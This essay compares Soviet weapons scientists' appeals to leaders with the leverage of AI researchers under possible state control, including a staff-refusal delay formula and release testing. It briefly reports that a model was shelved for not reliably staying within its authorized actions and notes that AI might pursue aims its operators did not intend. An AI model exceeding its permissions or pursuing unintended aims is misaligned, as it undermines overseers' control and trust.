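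So physics might have survived without the bomb, but some evidence that the bomb helped doesn't depend on anything Stalin said. The committee's accusers went after Landau, whose group did calculations for the bomb project, but they left the project's leaders alone, which looks like caution about people the government needed. That caution had limits. After the attack on genetics, *Time* reported that officials had left physicists in peace because of the bomb, but that the *Literary Gazette* had now begun to attack them too.

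### Protection without a say over weapons

Lev Altshuler's case is a clearer example because it concerned one man and one decision. Altshuler openly defended genetics against Lysenko, but Beria wanted to know only whether the laboratory needed him. Khariton kept him at the Installation, though the geneticists who had lost their jobs did not get them back.

The protection also depended on who asked for it. The Independent calls Khariton one of the few people who could telephone Beria and tell him that someone was not to be exiled. An equally skilled physicist whose director disliked him or lacked such access would have been in a much weaker position.

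After Stalin's death, the nuclear scientists used their standing to help other fields. *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* describes prominent physicists and biologists with ties to defence projects, especially nuclear ones, arguing for genetics at meetings of the Academy's governing body. The Academy's new Siberian branch opened a genetics institute. The scientists influenced science policy, but slowly, and genetics returned to the universities only after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

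Cases in which the state's dependence gave scientists a say over weapons are harder to find. Kapitsa was as eminent as any physicist in the country, and the project went on without him after 1946. If Landau is right, scientists did not even control the direction of ordinary research. The KGB recorded his complaint that "research areas are dictated from above" in a 1957 report, which the Bukovsky Archive published as *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017).

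Kojevnikov offers the best candidate for a case in which scientists changed Soviet policy. In 1954 Kurchatov and three other scientists worked with Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, on an assessment of thermonuclear war. They concluded that no practical defence was possible, and that about 100 large hydrogen bombs would produce enough radiation to end human life. Kojevnikov believes that their arguments eventually persuaded Khrushchev to announce in 1956 that major wars were avoidable and that the Soviet Union could coexist peacefully with capitalist countries.

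If he is right, scientists changed the official doctrine on war, which is much more than anyone managed under Stalin. But two years passed between the assessment and the speech, and Khrushchev had political reasons to want calmer relations with the West. Any influence the scientists had came from knowing something about radiation that the leaders did not, and a minister helped them say it. They hadn't threatened to stop work, and a scientist can have this kind of influence while being quite easy to replace. It also didn't slow weapons development, since the two-stage hydrogen bomb went ahead in 1955.

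Kojevnikov gives an older example of the difference between the two kinds of influence. In January 1921 leading academics met Lenin to plead for Petrograd professors who had gone on strike over miserable living conditions and the government's treatment of universities, and they obtained minor concessions. When some of the same people proposed research to the Bolsheviks, they often received quick and enthusiastic approval. The government needed them just as much on both occasions, but it granted their requests more readily when it wanted the same thing.

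The rocket designer Sergei Korolev had a similar experience. In 1956 he asked Khrushchev to let him use one test of a new intercontinental missile to launch a satellite. Khrushchev agreed after hearing that this would not delay the missile, and the result was Sputnik. Khrushchev would presumably have been less willing to agree if the satellite had delayed the missile.

A scientist who was hard to replace could also lose his freedom to refuse. In early 1949 Beria personally arranged for Sakharov to move from his Moscow institute to the weapons laboratory. A less talented physicist could have stayed at the institute, but sakharov.space describes the offer to Sakharov as impossible to decline.

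This suggests that the state's dependence on its scientists protected them and, to some extent, their scientific methods, but gave them no veto over the weapons. However, no large group of Soviet weapons scientists ever stopped work together to change a decision, so nobody knows how Stalin or Khrushchev would have responded. Stalin would probably have shot some of them, but Khrushchev's response is harder to guess.

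### How hard AI researchers are to replace

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay that a venture capitalist wrote at the start of Trump's second term, argues that AI researchers have unusual power because they are hard to replace. It says most technology companies can choose among thousands of people for almost any job, but AI laboratories can't, because their work is closer to science than to ordinary programming. Researchers may need a doctorate, which takes years, and they have to manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody has run before. An unnamed technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Leading researchers were earning $5 million a year or more.

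The figure of 100 is weak evidence because it is one person's guess and, according to the essay, the number has grown. Several companies in the United States and China now train models near the frontier, so the true number is probably several times higher. It may still not be very different from the 140 or so nuclear physicists the Soviet Union had in 1945. The salaries are better evidence, since companies don't usually pay $5 million for someone they can easily replace.

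Brookings also notes that researchers have used this power to resist military contracts, ask regulators to investigate their own employers and push executives into creating oversight bodies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

The OpenAI episode is the nearest thing to a test of mass refusal, and the staff won. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could leave without giving up their work or much of their pay. A single government programme would remove that option, at least for anyone who wanted to keep working on frontier models. The staff were also demanding the return of their chief executive, not that the company stop building something. He wanted to come back and had powerful investors on his side. The Brookings author concedes that a single employee may be unable to stop a release,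 that executives control the budgets, and that when people resign in protest, others with similar ideas take their places.

State control could make researchers harder to replace in one respect. If the work required a security clearance, many of the best candidates would be ineligible because they are foreign nationals, and the rest might wait months for approval. Researchers who were already cleared would therefore be more valuable, though officials would also be more eager to stop them from leaving.

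### If AI does the research

Soviet officials had to train new physicists to replace the ones they had, but a government in charge of an AI laboratory might be able to replace its researchers with the system they had built. The researchers' bargaining power depends on the state needing their labour. If an AI system could choose experiments, write the code, run the tests and interpret the results, it would supply that labour instead. The government would already have the trained model and the chips, and it could run as many copies as the chips allowed, so the work would continue even if all the researchers resigned at once.

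Estimates of how close this is vary, and most of the numbers come from the laboratories. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is in effect partly a self-assessment by Claude.

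The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people continue to set the priorities. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to step in.

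Outside evidence is more limited and less favourable to AI. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both sets of results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models have since surpassed the one the agents used. Still, the results suggest that AI will take over the engineering before the judgement. A government could then manage with far fewer people but still depend heavily on those who remained.

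The growth from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months matters more than either number alone. If a researcher plans to object once the technology becomes really dangerous, the government may no longer need them by then. This is a serious problem for anyone counting on staff to act as a last safeguard, because staff would have the most power before they had much reason to use it.

### Estimating how long a refusal would delay the work

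A simple formula shows how these considerations fit together:

**Expected delay = share of staff who stop work × months needed to replace the whole team × share of the work that AI cannot do**

Suppose 30 percent of the researchers stop work, replacing the entire team would take 18 months, and people must still do 80 percent of the work because AI cannot. The delay is 0.30 × 18 × 0.80, or about 4.3 months. If AI improves until people must do only 20 percent of the work, the same refusal causes a delay of about 1.1 months. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long a frontier team would take to replace or knows what share of it would refuse.

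| Share who stop work | Delay if AI cannot do 80% of the work | Delay if AI cannot do 20% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 30% | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 60% | 8.6 months | 2.2 months |

Anthropic's 26 percent covers work that Claude leads under supervision, which is different from what it could do after the supervisors walked out, so it would be a mistake to put that figure straight into the formula. Doing so would leave 74 percent for people and give a delay of 4.0 months in the 30 percent case. If AI could do nothing without the supervisors, the delay would be 5.4 months.

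The Soviet figures allow a rough estimate of how long a refusal would delay the work without AI. The first large classes of nuclear specialists graduated about four years after the government ordered their training. With a replacement time of 48 months, a refusal by 30 percent would have delayed the work by 14.4 months. That is shorter than the delay Stalin tolerated when the first Soviet test missed its original date by two years.

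How much a four-month delay matters depends on the competition. A government that thinks it is years ahead of its rivals can wait for new staff. If it thinks a rival is three months behind, it might make concessions to avoid the delay or order people back to work.

The formula also assumes that the affected work waits until every position is filled. If the remaining 70 percent of the team carry on and replacements arrive at a steady rate, the project loses much less. In the first example, the missing share falls from 30 percent to zero over 5.4 months, so the project loses about 0.8 months of the whole team's work, or 0.65 months after subtracting what AI can do.

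Rare individual knowledge, by contrast, can make the state more dependent on its researchers than the formula implies. The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, so losing five people from a team of 500 would barely slow the work. But if those five are the only ones who know why large training runs fail, the whole team may have to wait for someone to work it out again. Good records and multiple laboratories would reduce this risk. The Soviet government opened a second weapons laboratory in the Urals in 1955, so it no longer relied on Khariton's alone.

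The formula also doesn't account for systems that already exist. Researchers who refuse to do research delay the next model, but the government keeps using the current one with a much smaller staff. If Soviet physicists had stopped designing bombs in 1956, the state would still have had all the bombs in its arsenal.

The need for people to check the AI's work is the omission that could help researchers most. An AI that does 95 percent of the research may also make mistakes that are hard to see, or pursue aims that its operators did not intend. Officials can't simply ask the same AI whether its results are sound, and any other models they might compare it with could share its faults. Like Beria with the British report of 1941, they would have material that might be extremely valuable but could not judge it themselves, so they would want experts they trusted. A handful of these experts could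 then hold up the whole programme by refusing to approve its results.

This kind of dependence could outlast the need for research labour, and it might grow as the systems become more capable. But it has two weaknesses as a source of influence. The government would choose the checkers, and would probably prefer people who were unlikely to object. Officials in a hurry could also skip the check. They would be taking a risk with a system they didn't understand, but the checkers' refusal only works if officials consider that risk worse than giving them what they want.

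## Private memos and appeals to leaders

Soviet weapons scientists never collectively stopped work to test their value to the state. But some asked the country's leaders to change decisions, and six of their appeals between 1954 and 1967 are well enough known to compare. The scientists made all six privately, to a handful of officials, and kept designing weapons when the officials refused. An AI researcher who writes a memo to the chief executive is making much the same kind of appeal.

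| Year | Request | Route and recipient | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Publish a warning that thermonuclear war could end life on Earth, and ban nuclear weapons | Kurchatov and three colleagues, through the minister Malyshev, to Khrushchev, Malenkov and Molotov | Publication refused | No immediate change; Khrushchev took a similar view by 1956 |
| 1958 | Delay new tests and develop substitutes for them | Sakharov, through Kurchatov, to Khrushchev | Refused | Tests resumed within weeks |
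| 1961 | Keep the pause in testing | Sakharov, by a note handed to Khrushchev | A long rebuke over dinner | Tests resumed, including the largest ever |
| 1962 | Cancel one of two nearly identical tests | Sakharov to the minister Slavsky, to a rival laboratory, then to Khrushchev by telephone | No help from any of them | Both tests took place |
| 1963 | Propose a test ban that leaves out underground tests | Adamsky's memorandum to Khrushchev, with Sakharov's backing | Khrushchev made the proposal | Treaty signed in August |
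| 1967 | Accept an American offer to limit missile defences, and let Sakharov publish on the subject | Sakharov, by letter to the party leadership | Publication refused | No immediate change; treaty in 1972 |

### The warning of 1954

The first appeal was the assessment of thermonuclear war that, in Kojevnikov's view, eventually changed Khrushchev's mind. The physicist Yuri Smirnov and the historian Vladislav Zubok describe how it passed through the leadership in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994). Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote it as an article for publication and called for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy. On 1 April 1954 Malyshev sent it to Khrushchev, with copies to Malenkov and to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. Malyshev suggested publishing it under the names of other scientists who were well known abroad and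 did not work on weapons.

The scientists finished their draft too late to have prompted Malenkov's speech of 12 March, in which he said that a new world war fought with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilization. The draft mentions two American hydrogen bomb tests, the second of which took place on 27 March, so they finished it at least two weeks after the speech. TIME's *THE COLD WAR*, a contemporary report, points out that Malenkov's warning was new to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that another war would destroy only capitalism.

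Smirnov and Zubok suggest that Malyshev or Kurchatov had briefed Malenkov beforehand. They may be right, but this is a guess. Malenkov also had another reason for alarm. The day before he spoke, news broke that an American test in the Pacific had forced unexpected evacuations.

Someone, presumably Khrushchev or Molotov, vetoed the article. Both men were competing with Malenkov for power and attacked him for his speech, which he publicly took back in April. Khrushchev called the remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful" at a party meeting the following January. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everybody was going to die, and said it would be better to hand out coffins now. Malenkov lost the premiership a few days later.

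The government did use the technical points in the draft that supported its existing policy, but it suppressed the warning that contradicted it. The scientists had framed the draft as a reply to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan, under which the nuclear powers would share material for peaceful reactors. They objected that such reactors also make plutonium, and that a plant of only 10,000 kilowatts could produce enough for dozens of bombs a year. Molotov included their arguments when he formally rejected the plan that spring.

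Smirnov and Zubok believe that the warning still reached the leaders it was meant for. In July 1955 Khrushchev's defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, told Eisenhower that he personally favoured getting rid of atomic and hydrogen weapons. Smirnov and Zubok also credit Kurchatov with a critical role in the change of doctrine in 1956. Smirnov worked at the institute named after Kurchatov, which may have led him to overstate that role. Zhukov probably didn't need a memo to see the danger, since in September 1954 he had directed an exercise in which a plane dropped a real atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site.

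### Sakharov's estimate of deaths from testing

Sakharov based his later appeals about nuclear testing on a calculation. In 1957 Kurchatov asked him to write an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", a design meant to leave less radioactive debris. Sakharov did more work on it than propaganda required. Neutrons from any hydrogen bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that spreads around the world, enters food and people, and takes about 5,700 years to lose half its radioactivity.

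The extra dose to any one person is tiny, but Sakharov assumed that every dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size. On that assumption, a very small risk to billions of people over thousands of years adds up to many deaths. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* gives his result for a one-megaton clean bomb as 6,600 deaths over 8,000 years. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, on sakharov.space, quotes his memoirs, where he gives a figure of 10,000 deaths for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. The higher figure probably includes the other kinds of fallout.

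Nobody could identify any of these victims, and specialists still argue about whether the harm from very small doses is proportional to the dose. Most of Sakharov's Soviet colleagues thought the tests practically safe, as did Edward Teller, the American weapons designer. But the Soviet government was willing to publish the estimate, so disbelief doesn't fully explain why it failed to stop the tests. Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's popular article in June 1958, and magazines for foreign readers printed it in several languages. Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet testing on 31 March, so an article about the dangers of testing embarrassed the Americans, who were still doing it.

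### Three attempts to stop tests

The United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they had planned, and Khrushchev soon ordered preparations to resume. Sakharov thought that such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union. In September 1958 he visited Kurchatov at his cottage in Moscow with five proposals:

- wait at least a year after Khrushchev's announcement, which was all the time the Americans and British had said they needed;
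- redesign the new devices so that the military could in principle deploy them without a test;
- drop the doctrine that no device could enter service untested;
- invest in computers, and use calculations in place of many explosions;
- develop experiments that would imitate parts of a device's operation without setting off the whole thing.

This was the most carefully prepared of the six appeals. Sakharov offered the government a way to keep improving its weapons without tests. The idea was technically sound in the long run, since the United States now maintains its warheads by simulation and partial experiments, but it was harder to argue for in 1958, when computers were slow and few. He also chose a good messenger in Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev.

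The seriously ill Kurchatov flew to the Crimea to see Khrushchev, who was on holiday. Khrushchev rejected the proposals, and the tests resumed on 30 September. Sakharov never learned the details, but he heard that the conversation had greatly annoyed Khrushchev and that Kurchatov did not regain Khrushchev's trust before dying in February 1960. If so, the scientists had also damaged their best means of reaching the leader.

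All the nuclear powers except France then stopped testing for almost three years. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and announced, without inviting discussion, that Soviet tests would start again. According to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, Sakharov passed him a note during the meeting. Sakharov wrote that new tests would help the Americans improve their weapons, and asked whether the tests would not do irreparable harm to the test-ban negotiations and to disarmament.

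Khrushchev answered in front of everyone at the dinner afterwards, speaking for half an hour or more. He said that Sakharov was "poking his nose where it doesn't belong" and should leave politics to the specialists. He argued that the Soviet Union had to negotiate from strength because its opponents understood nothing else.

Khrushchev explained himself more calmly eight weeks later to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister. According to the Soviet record of the meeting, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1961), he said that the West had answered his proposals on Germany with threats of war, leaving him to choose between giving in and showing his strength. He added that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer than a third as many explosions as the United States, Britain and France. In response to complaints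 about poisoning the atmosphere, he didn't deny that tests were harmful. He compared the Western governments to an executioner who waits for a sick prisoner to recover before hanging him, since they claimed to care about health while stockpiling weapons that could end all life.

Khrushchev also admitted to Nehru that the tests had made it harder for President Kennedy to compromise, which was close to what Sakharov had told Khrushchev in July. A memo works best when it tells a leader something new, but Khrushchev seems to have known about this drawback and decided that the show of strength was more important.

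Sakharov then helped to build the bomb that Khrushchev wanted for the show, and by his own account went "all out" to get the most from that autumn's tests. The biggest, on 30 October, yielded at least 50 megatons. It won him his third gold medal as a Hero of Socialist Labour, which Khrushchev pinned on him in person. He also proposed sending such bombs into enemy ports on giant nuclear-powered torpedoes, because he worried that bombers were too easy to shoot down. An admiral found the plan shocking, according to the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker*. Khrushchev could reasonably conclude that Sakharov would keep working on weapons even when his advice was ignored.

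Sakharov may have saved more lives as the bomb's designer than he did with any of his notes about testing. The device could have produced 100 megatons. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb* credits Sakharov with the decision to halve its power, partly to limit the damage to people and the environment. At 10,000 deaths per megaton, a reduction of 50 megatons would prevent about 500,000 deaths. Khrushchev gave the public a different reason, that a full-size explosion might break windows in the Soviet Union. Whoever made the decision, it did not conflict with what Khrushchev wanted, because the bomb still produced the most powerful explosion in history.

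The following year Sakharov tried to prevent one test. The Installation and its rival laboratory in the Urals had designed warheads of about the same power, and the ministry planned to test both. Sakharov first asked Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, to cancel one of the tests, but Slavsky refused. Sakharov then told Yevgeny Zababakhin, who ran the rival laboratory, that he was willing to withdraw his own device.

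The Urals device exploded on 25 September 1962 and performed as its designers had calculated, but it was somewhat heavier than Sakharov's, so the military had a reason to want his. It could not have his device without a test under the doctrine he had asked Khrushchev to drop in 1958. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev but failed to stop the second test. Slavsky secretly moved it several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not interfere again, and it took place on 27 September. Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept. Lists of Soviet tests put the explosion at about 20 megatons, which by Sakharov's estimate meant some 200,000 deaths.

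### The test ban of 1963

The one clear success came the next year. Talks on banning all nuclear tests had begun in 1958 and were stuck on how to detect explosions underground. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb* dates the proposal to the spring of 1963, when Viktor Adamsky, a physicist who worked under Sakharov, suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries can detect explosions there without sending inspectors, and those explosions spread nearly all the fallout. Adamsky set this out in a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his authority and connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly. On 2 July, Khrushchev offered the Americans such a ban. Kennedy accepted, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

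Adamsky later told the story himself in *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Sakharov was proud of his part in the treaty and thought it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. *Responsibility of the Scientist* goes further and says the breakthrough became possible only after Sakharov convinced Khrushchev.

That probably gives Sakharov too much credit. Eisenhower had proposed banning atmospheric tests first years earlier, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea. In September 1961 Khrushchev complained to Nehru that the Americans wanted to ban atmospheric explosions while continuing to test underground. The United States and Britain formally offered a treaty covering the same three environments in August 1962. The American Institute of Physics describes Sakharov as persuading the Soviet leaders to accept an American proposal.

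The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and von Hippel (2017) says in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* that it sobered both countries for a time. Both had also just finished large series of tests. Khrushchev might well have agreed to the ban without hearing from Adamsky, perhaps a little later.

Even a short delay to the treaty could have mattered a great deal. If the memorandum prevented one more 20-megaton explosion, it saved some 200,000 people by Sakharov's estimate. But the treaty required very little of the weapons programme, which continued testing underground.

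### The missile-defence letter of 1967

In June 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to limits on missile defences. The Americans feared that each side would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. Kosygin wasn't interested, because he saw nothing wrong with weapons that only protected people.

Sakharov thought the Americans were right. In a secret letter to the party leadership on 21 July, described by his biographer Gennady Gorelik, he argued that an attacker could overwhelm any defence for much less than it cost to build, and that the richer and technically stronger United States would have the advantage in a race to build shields. He therefore advised accepting the American offer. He also enclosed an article on the subject and asked to publish it in the Soviet press, hoping it would help the American scientists who opposed missile defence,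 but the leadership refused.

Five years later, in 1972, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Sakharov had been right about Soviet interests, but by then he had no access to secret work or to the leadership, and the government had learned much more about how difficult and expensive such systems were. He had meanwhile turned to the public with his 1968 essay.

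### What separated success from failure

Three of the five failed appeals, in 1958, 1961 and 1962, came after Khrushchev or his minister had made the decision. A leader who reverses himself has to explain why to the people he has just given orders to, and in 1961 Khrushchev would have had to do so in front of a room full of them. The scientists could not easily have spoken earlier, since they usually heard about a decision when officials told them to carry it out. Their timing therefore depended partly on whether officials let them know what the government was considering.

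But timing can't fully explain why Sakharov's letter had no visible effect. Kosygin had turned the Americans down in June 1967, but the question was still open enough for the two governments to start negotiating over it two years later.

A practical solution helped in 1963 by removing the dispute over underground inspection. In 1961 Sakharov had only asked Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Yet Sakharov's five proposals of 1958 contained more engineering than Adamsky's 1963 memorandum, and Khrushchev rejected them too. Standing and access made even less difference, getting the scientists a hearing but not agreement. Malyshev was a deputy premier, Kurchatov ran the science of the whole project, and Sakharov could hand Khrushchev a note or reach him by telephone.

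The best explanation for the results is that leaders granted requests that suited what they already wanted. The estimate of deaths from fallout shows this most clearly, because the evidence stayed the same while its usefulness to Khrushchev changed. He approved its publication in June 1958 as an argument against American tests, but went ahead with his own tests that September. In 1961 he wanted to look strong over Berlin. By the summer of 1963 he wanted an agreement, and was willing to accept the same kind of ban that he had dismissed to Nehru.

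If a leader agrees mainly to what he already wants, a memo changes little, and the appeals most likely to succeed are the weakest evidence of leverage. A scientist can then have influence only by showing the leader a less harmful way to get what he wants, or by helping him get it sooner. Adamsky may have done this with the treaty, and Sakharov may have done it when he halved the bomb's yield.

The scientists might have had more influence as a group. In October 1955, 297 scientists, including Sakharov and other physicists from the atomic project, signed a letter to the Central Committee against Lysenko's hold on biology. The letter infuriated Khrushchev, but he punished none of the signatories, and Lysenko's influence began to decline. Each of the six weapons appeals came from between one and five people. Nobody could have collected 297 signatures on a letter about the schedule of secret tests,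 because few of the 1955 signatories were allowed to know it. AI researchers working under classification would have the same difficulty gathering signatures.

### A security memo at OpenAI

Staff at AI laboratories write memos too. The best-known case is Aschenbrenner's, which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. In 2023, while working at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets. Colleagues and some senior managers told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

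OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking. By his account, the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shown to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that July that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Nobody outside the company can determine which account of the memo's role is right.

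Aschenbrenner bypassed his managers and appealed to the board, as Sakharov had bypassed Slavsky and appealed to Khrushchev. Sakharov kept his post for another six years, perhaps because the Soviet state could tolerate private appeals from someone with no outside audience. Aschenbrenner could reach an outside audience, and he published *Situational Awareness* within two months of losing his job.

Aschenbrenner's request also suited OpenAI better than Sakharov's had suited Khrushchev, since the company had good commercial reasons to protect its secrets. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board and to the committee responsible for safety and security. There is no evidence that the memo led to this, but OpenAI moved in the direction Aschenbrenner had recommended after firing him, much as Khrushchev moved toward Malenkov's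 position after ousting him.

### Release tests

A laboratory can also decide in advance that a model must pass certain tests before release. In September 2026, after internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Sakharov never managed to persuade Soviet leaders by memo to hold back a system that was nearly ready.

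Researchers who run such a test have several advantages over a colleague who writes a memo. The procedure requires the results before the decision is made. The company has already agreed on what counts as failure, so an executive who wants to go ahead has to justify an exception, whereas Sakharov had to justify his objection. The result also doesn't depend on one person's reputation or courage, since a junior engineer can report a failed test without telling the chief executive how to run the company.

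Executives still hold most of the power. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he chooses decides. The company could also relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Executives also set the schedule. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it had the results. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners. Control of the schedule also helped Slavsky prevail over Sakharov in 1962, when he changed the time of a nuclear test.

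The Astra decision is also only weak evidence that staff can stop a release that executives want. A product that exceeds its permissions is bad for business, so the researchers and their managers may have agreed from the start. A harder case would be a highly profitable model that behaved perfectly but failed a test that only the safety staff cared about.

If the government made release decisions, some tests would probably survive, because armies like to know that their equipment works. The Soviet programme had a strict rule that no device could enter service untested, and Sakharov wanted to abolish it because it required more explosions. A formal test helps people who worry about a technology only if it measures what they worry about.

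A test like the one that GPT-6.1 Astra failed could easily carry over into a military programme, because generals have good reason to reject a model that exceeds its orders. But a test of whether a model will help to spy on the population might be rescored so that refusal counts as a failure. Anthropic treats such refusal as a safeguard, while the Pentagon treated restrictions of this kind as a defect in the product.

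The government could also keep a test but weaken the office that runs it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. A major weapon can't normally go into full production until the office has reported on it to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, but the legal requirement stayed the same. The Pentagon's 2023 rules on autonomous weapons require senior officials to review a new system before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need.

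Secrecy would make such exceptions easier to grant. If a company overrides its own release test, hundreds of employees may know, and some of them can resign or talk to a journalist. In a classified programme, only the official who signed the waiver and the few researchers who ran the test might know, and the researchers' only remaining option would be to write the official a memo.

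## Whether the leader will listen

Scientists who wanted to slow the arms race had more success with Mikhail Gorbachev than with Khrushchev or Brezhnev. Within two years of taking power in March 1985, he stopped nuclear tests, let American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, and dropped a condition that had been blocking a missile treaty. Scientists had argued for all three. Until 1989 Gorbachev governed through much the same institutions as his predecessors, so state control alone can't explain why he responded to scientists so differently.

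### Evangelista's paradox

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has the best-known explanation of why scientists were able to change Soviet security policy. When scholars began to study private groups that work across borders, in the 1970s, they expected such groups to influence democracies more than dictatorships, and trade or the environment more than defence. Soviet security policy should therefore have been among the hardest things for scientists to change, as Evangelista notes in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995).

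*The paradox of state strength* (1995) argues that scientists and other advocates of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, when the country gained contested elections and a freer press, they could promote their ideas more openly but had less success getting them carried out.

Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a centralized state. In January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee for permission just to send a delegation to Geneva for one of the Pugwash meetings, where Eastern and Western scientists discussed arms control. But once the leader accepts an idea, few people can block it. More people could do so when obedience weakened. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, later said that people carry out directives only if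 they share the interests of those in command or are afraid of them.

*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) extends the argument back to the 1950s and concludes that these contacts were sometimes crucial because they gave a closed society information and ideas. In a review, Abrams (2001) praises the book for comparing the scientists' influence with other explanations, but he was not a neutral judge because he had helped to lead an international physicians' group that appears in it.

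A leader who can adopt advice without persuading anyone else can presumably drop it just as easily. Researchers who depend on one person's goodwill could then lose their influence if his mood changed or he was replaced.

### How the advisers reached Gorbachev

The two most important Soviet advisers were Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Academy, and Roald Sagdeev, who directed its Space Research Institute. Both travelled, and neither was a bomb designer in a closed city. From 1981, an Academy group met regularly with senior American physicists who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons.

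In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to protect the United States from missiles, partly with weapons in space. In response, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists, and a group from the Academy published a letter asking whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. Von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, writes in *Arms Control Physics* that only the federation replied directly. It had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science over the treatment of Sakharov, but it sent a delegation to Moscow that November.

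Velikhov's connection with Gorbachev was partly luck. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall that the Central Committee invited him in December 1984 to accompany Gorbachev, then a young member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev was running the country, and Velikhov became a close adviser.

Velikhov was also easier to talk to than the rest of the government. In April 1986 von Hippel went with a group of foreign legislators to see Shevardnadze, who served them tea and cookies and replied politely. Von Hippel couldn't tell whether the visit had achieved anything, so he suggested seeing Velikhov as well. Velikhov began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the conversation they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the next month.

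### The review of missile defence

Soviet scientists had been arguing since the late 1960s with their own missile-defence enthusiasts, who first proposed destroying incoming warheads with lasers or particle beams. Velikhov, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), says that Khariton insisted on a frank written critique, and that the government stopped the programme around the time of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey took a plan for orbital interceptors directly to Brezhnev. A commission under a deputy defence minister reviewed it, and the leadership rejected it.

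So scientists could help block a weapon under Brezhnev too. They argued that it wouldn't work, an argument any leader has reason to hear, and other officials supported them.

After Reagan's speech, the Soviet defence industry's coordinating body asked a commission under Velikhov, with members from science, the armed forces and industry, to review the technology. The commission concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Velikhov's committee of scientists also did a public study, using descriptions from American trade magazines and rough calculations. It found that overcoming a space-based defence would cost much less than building one, the same conclusion Sakharov had reached about missile defence in his 1967 letter.

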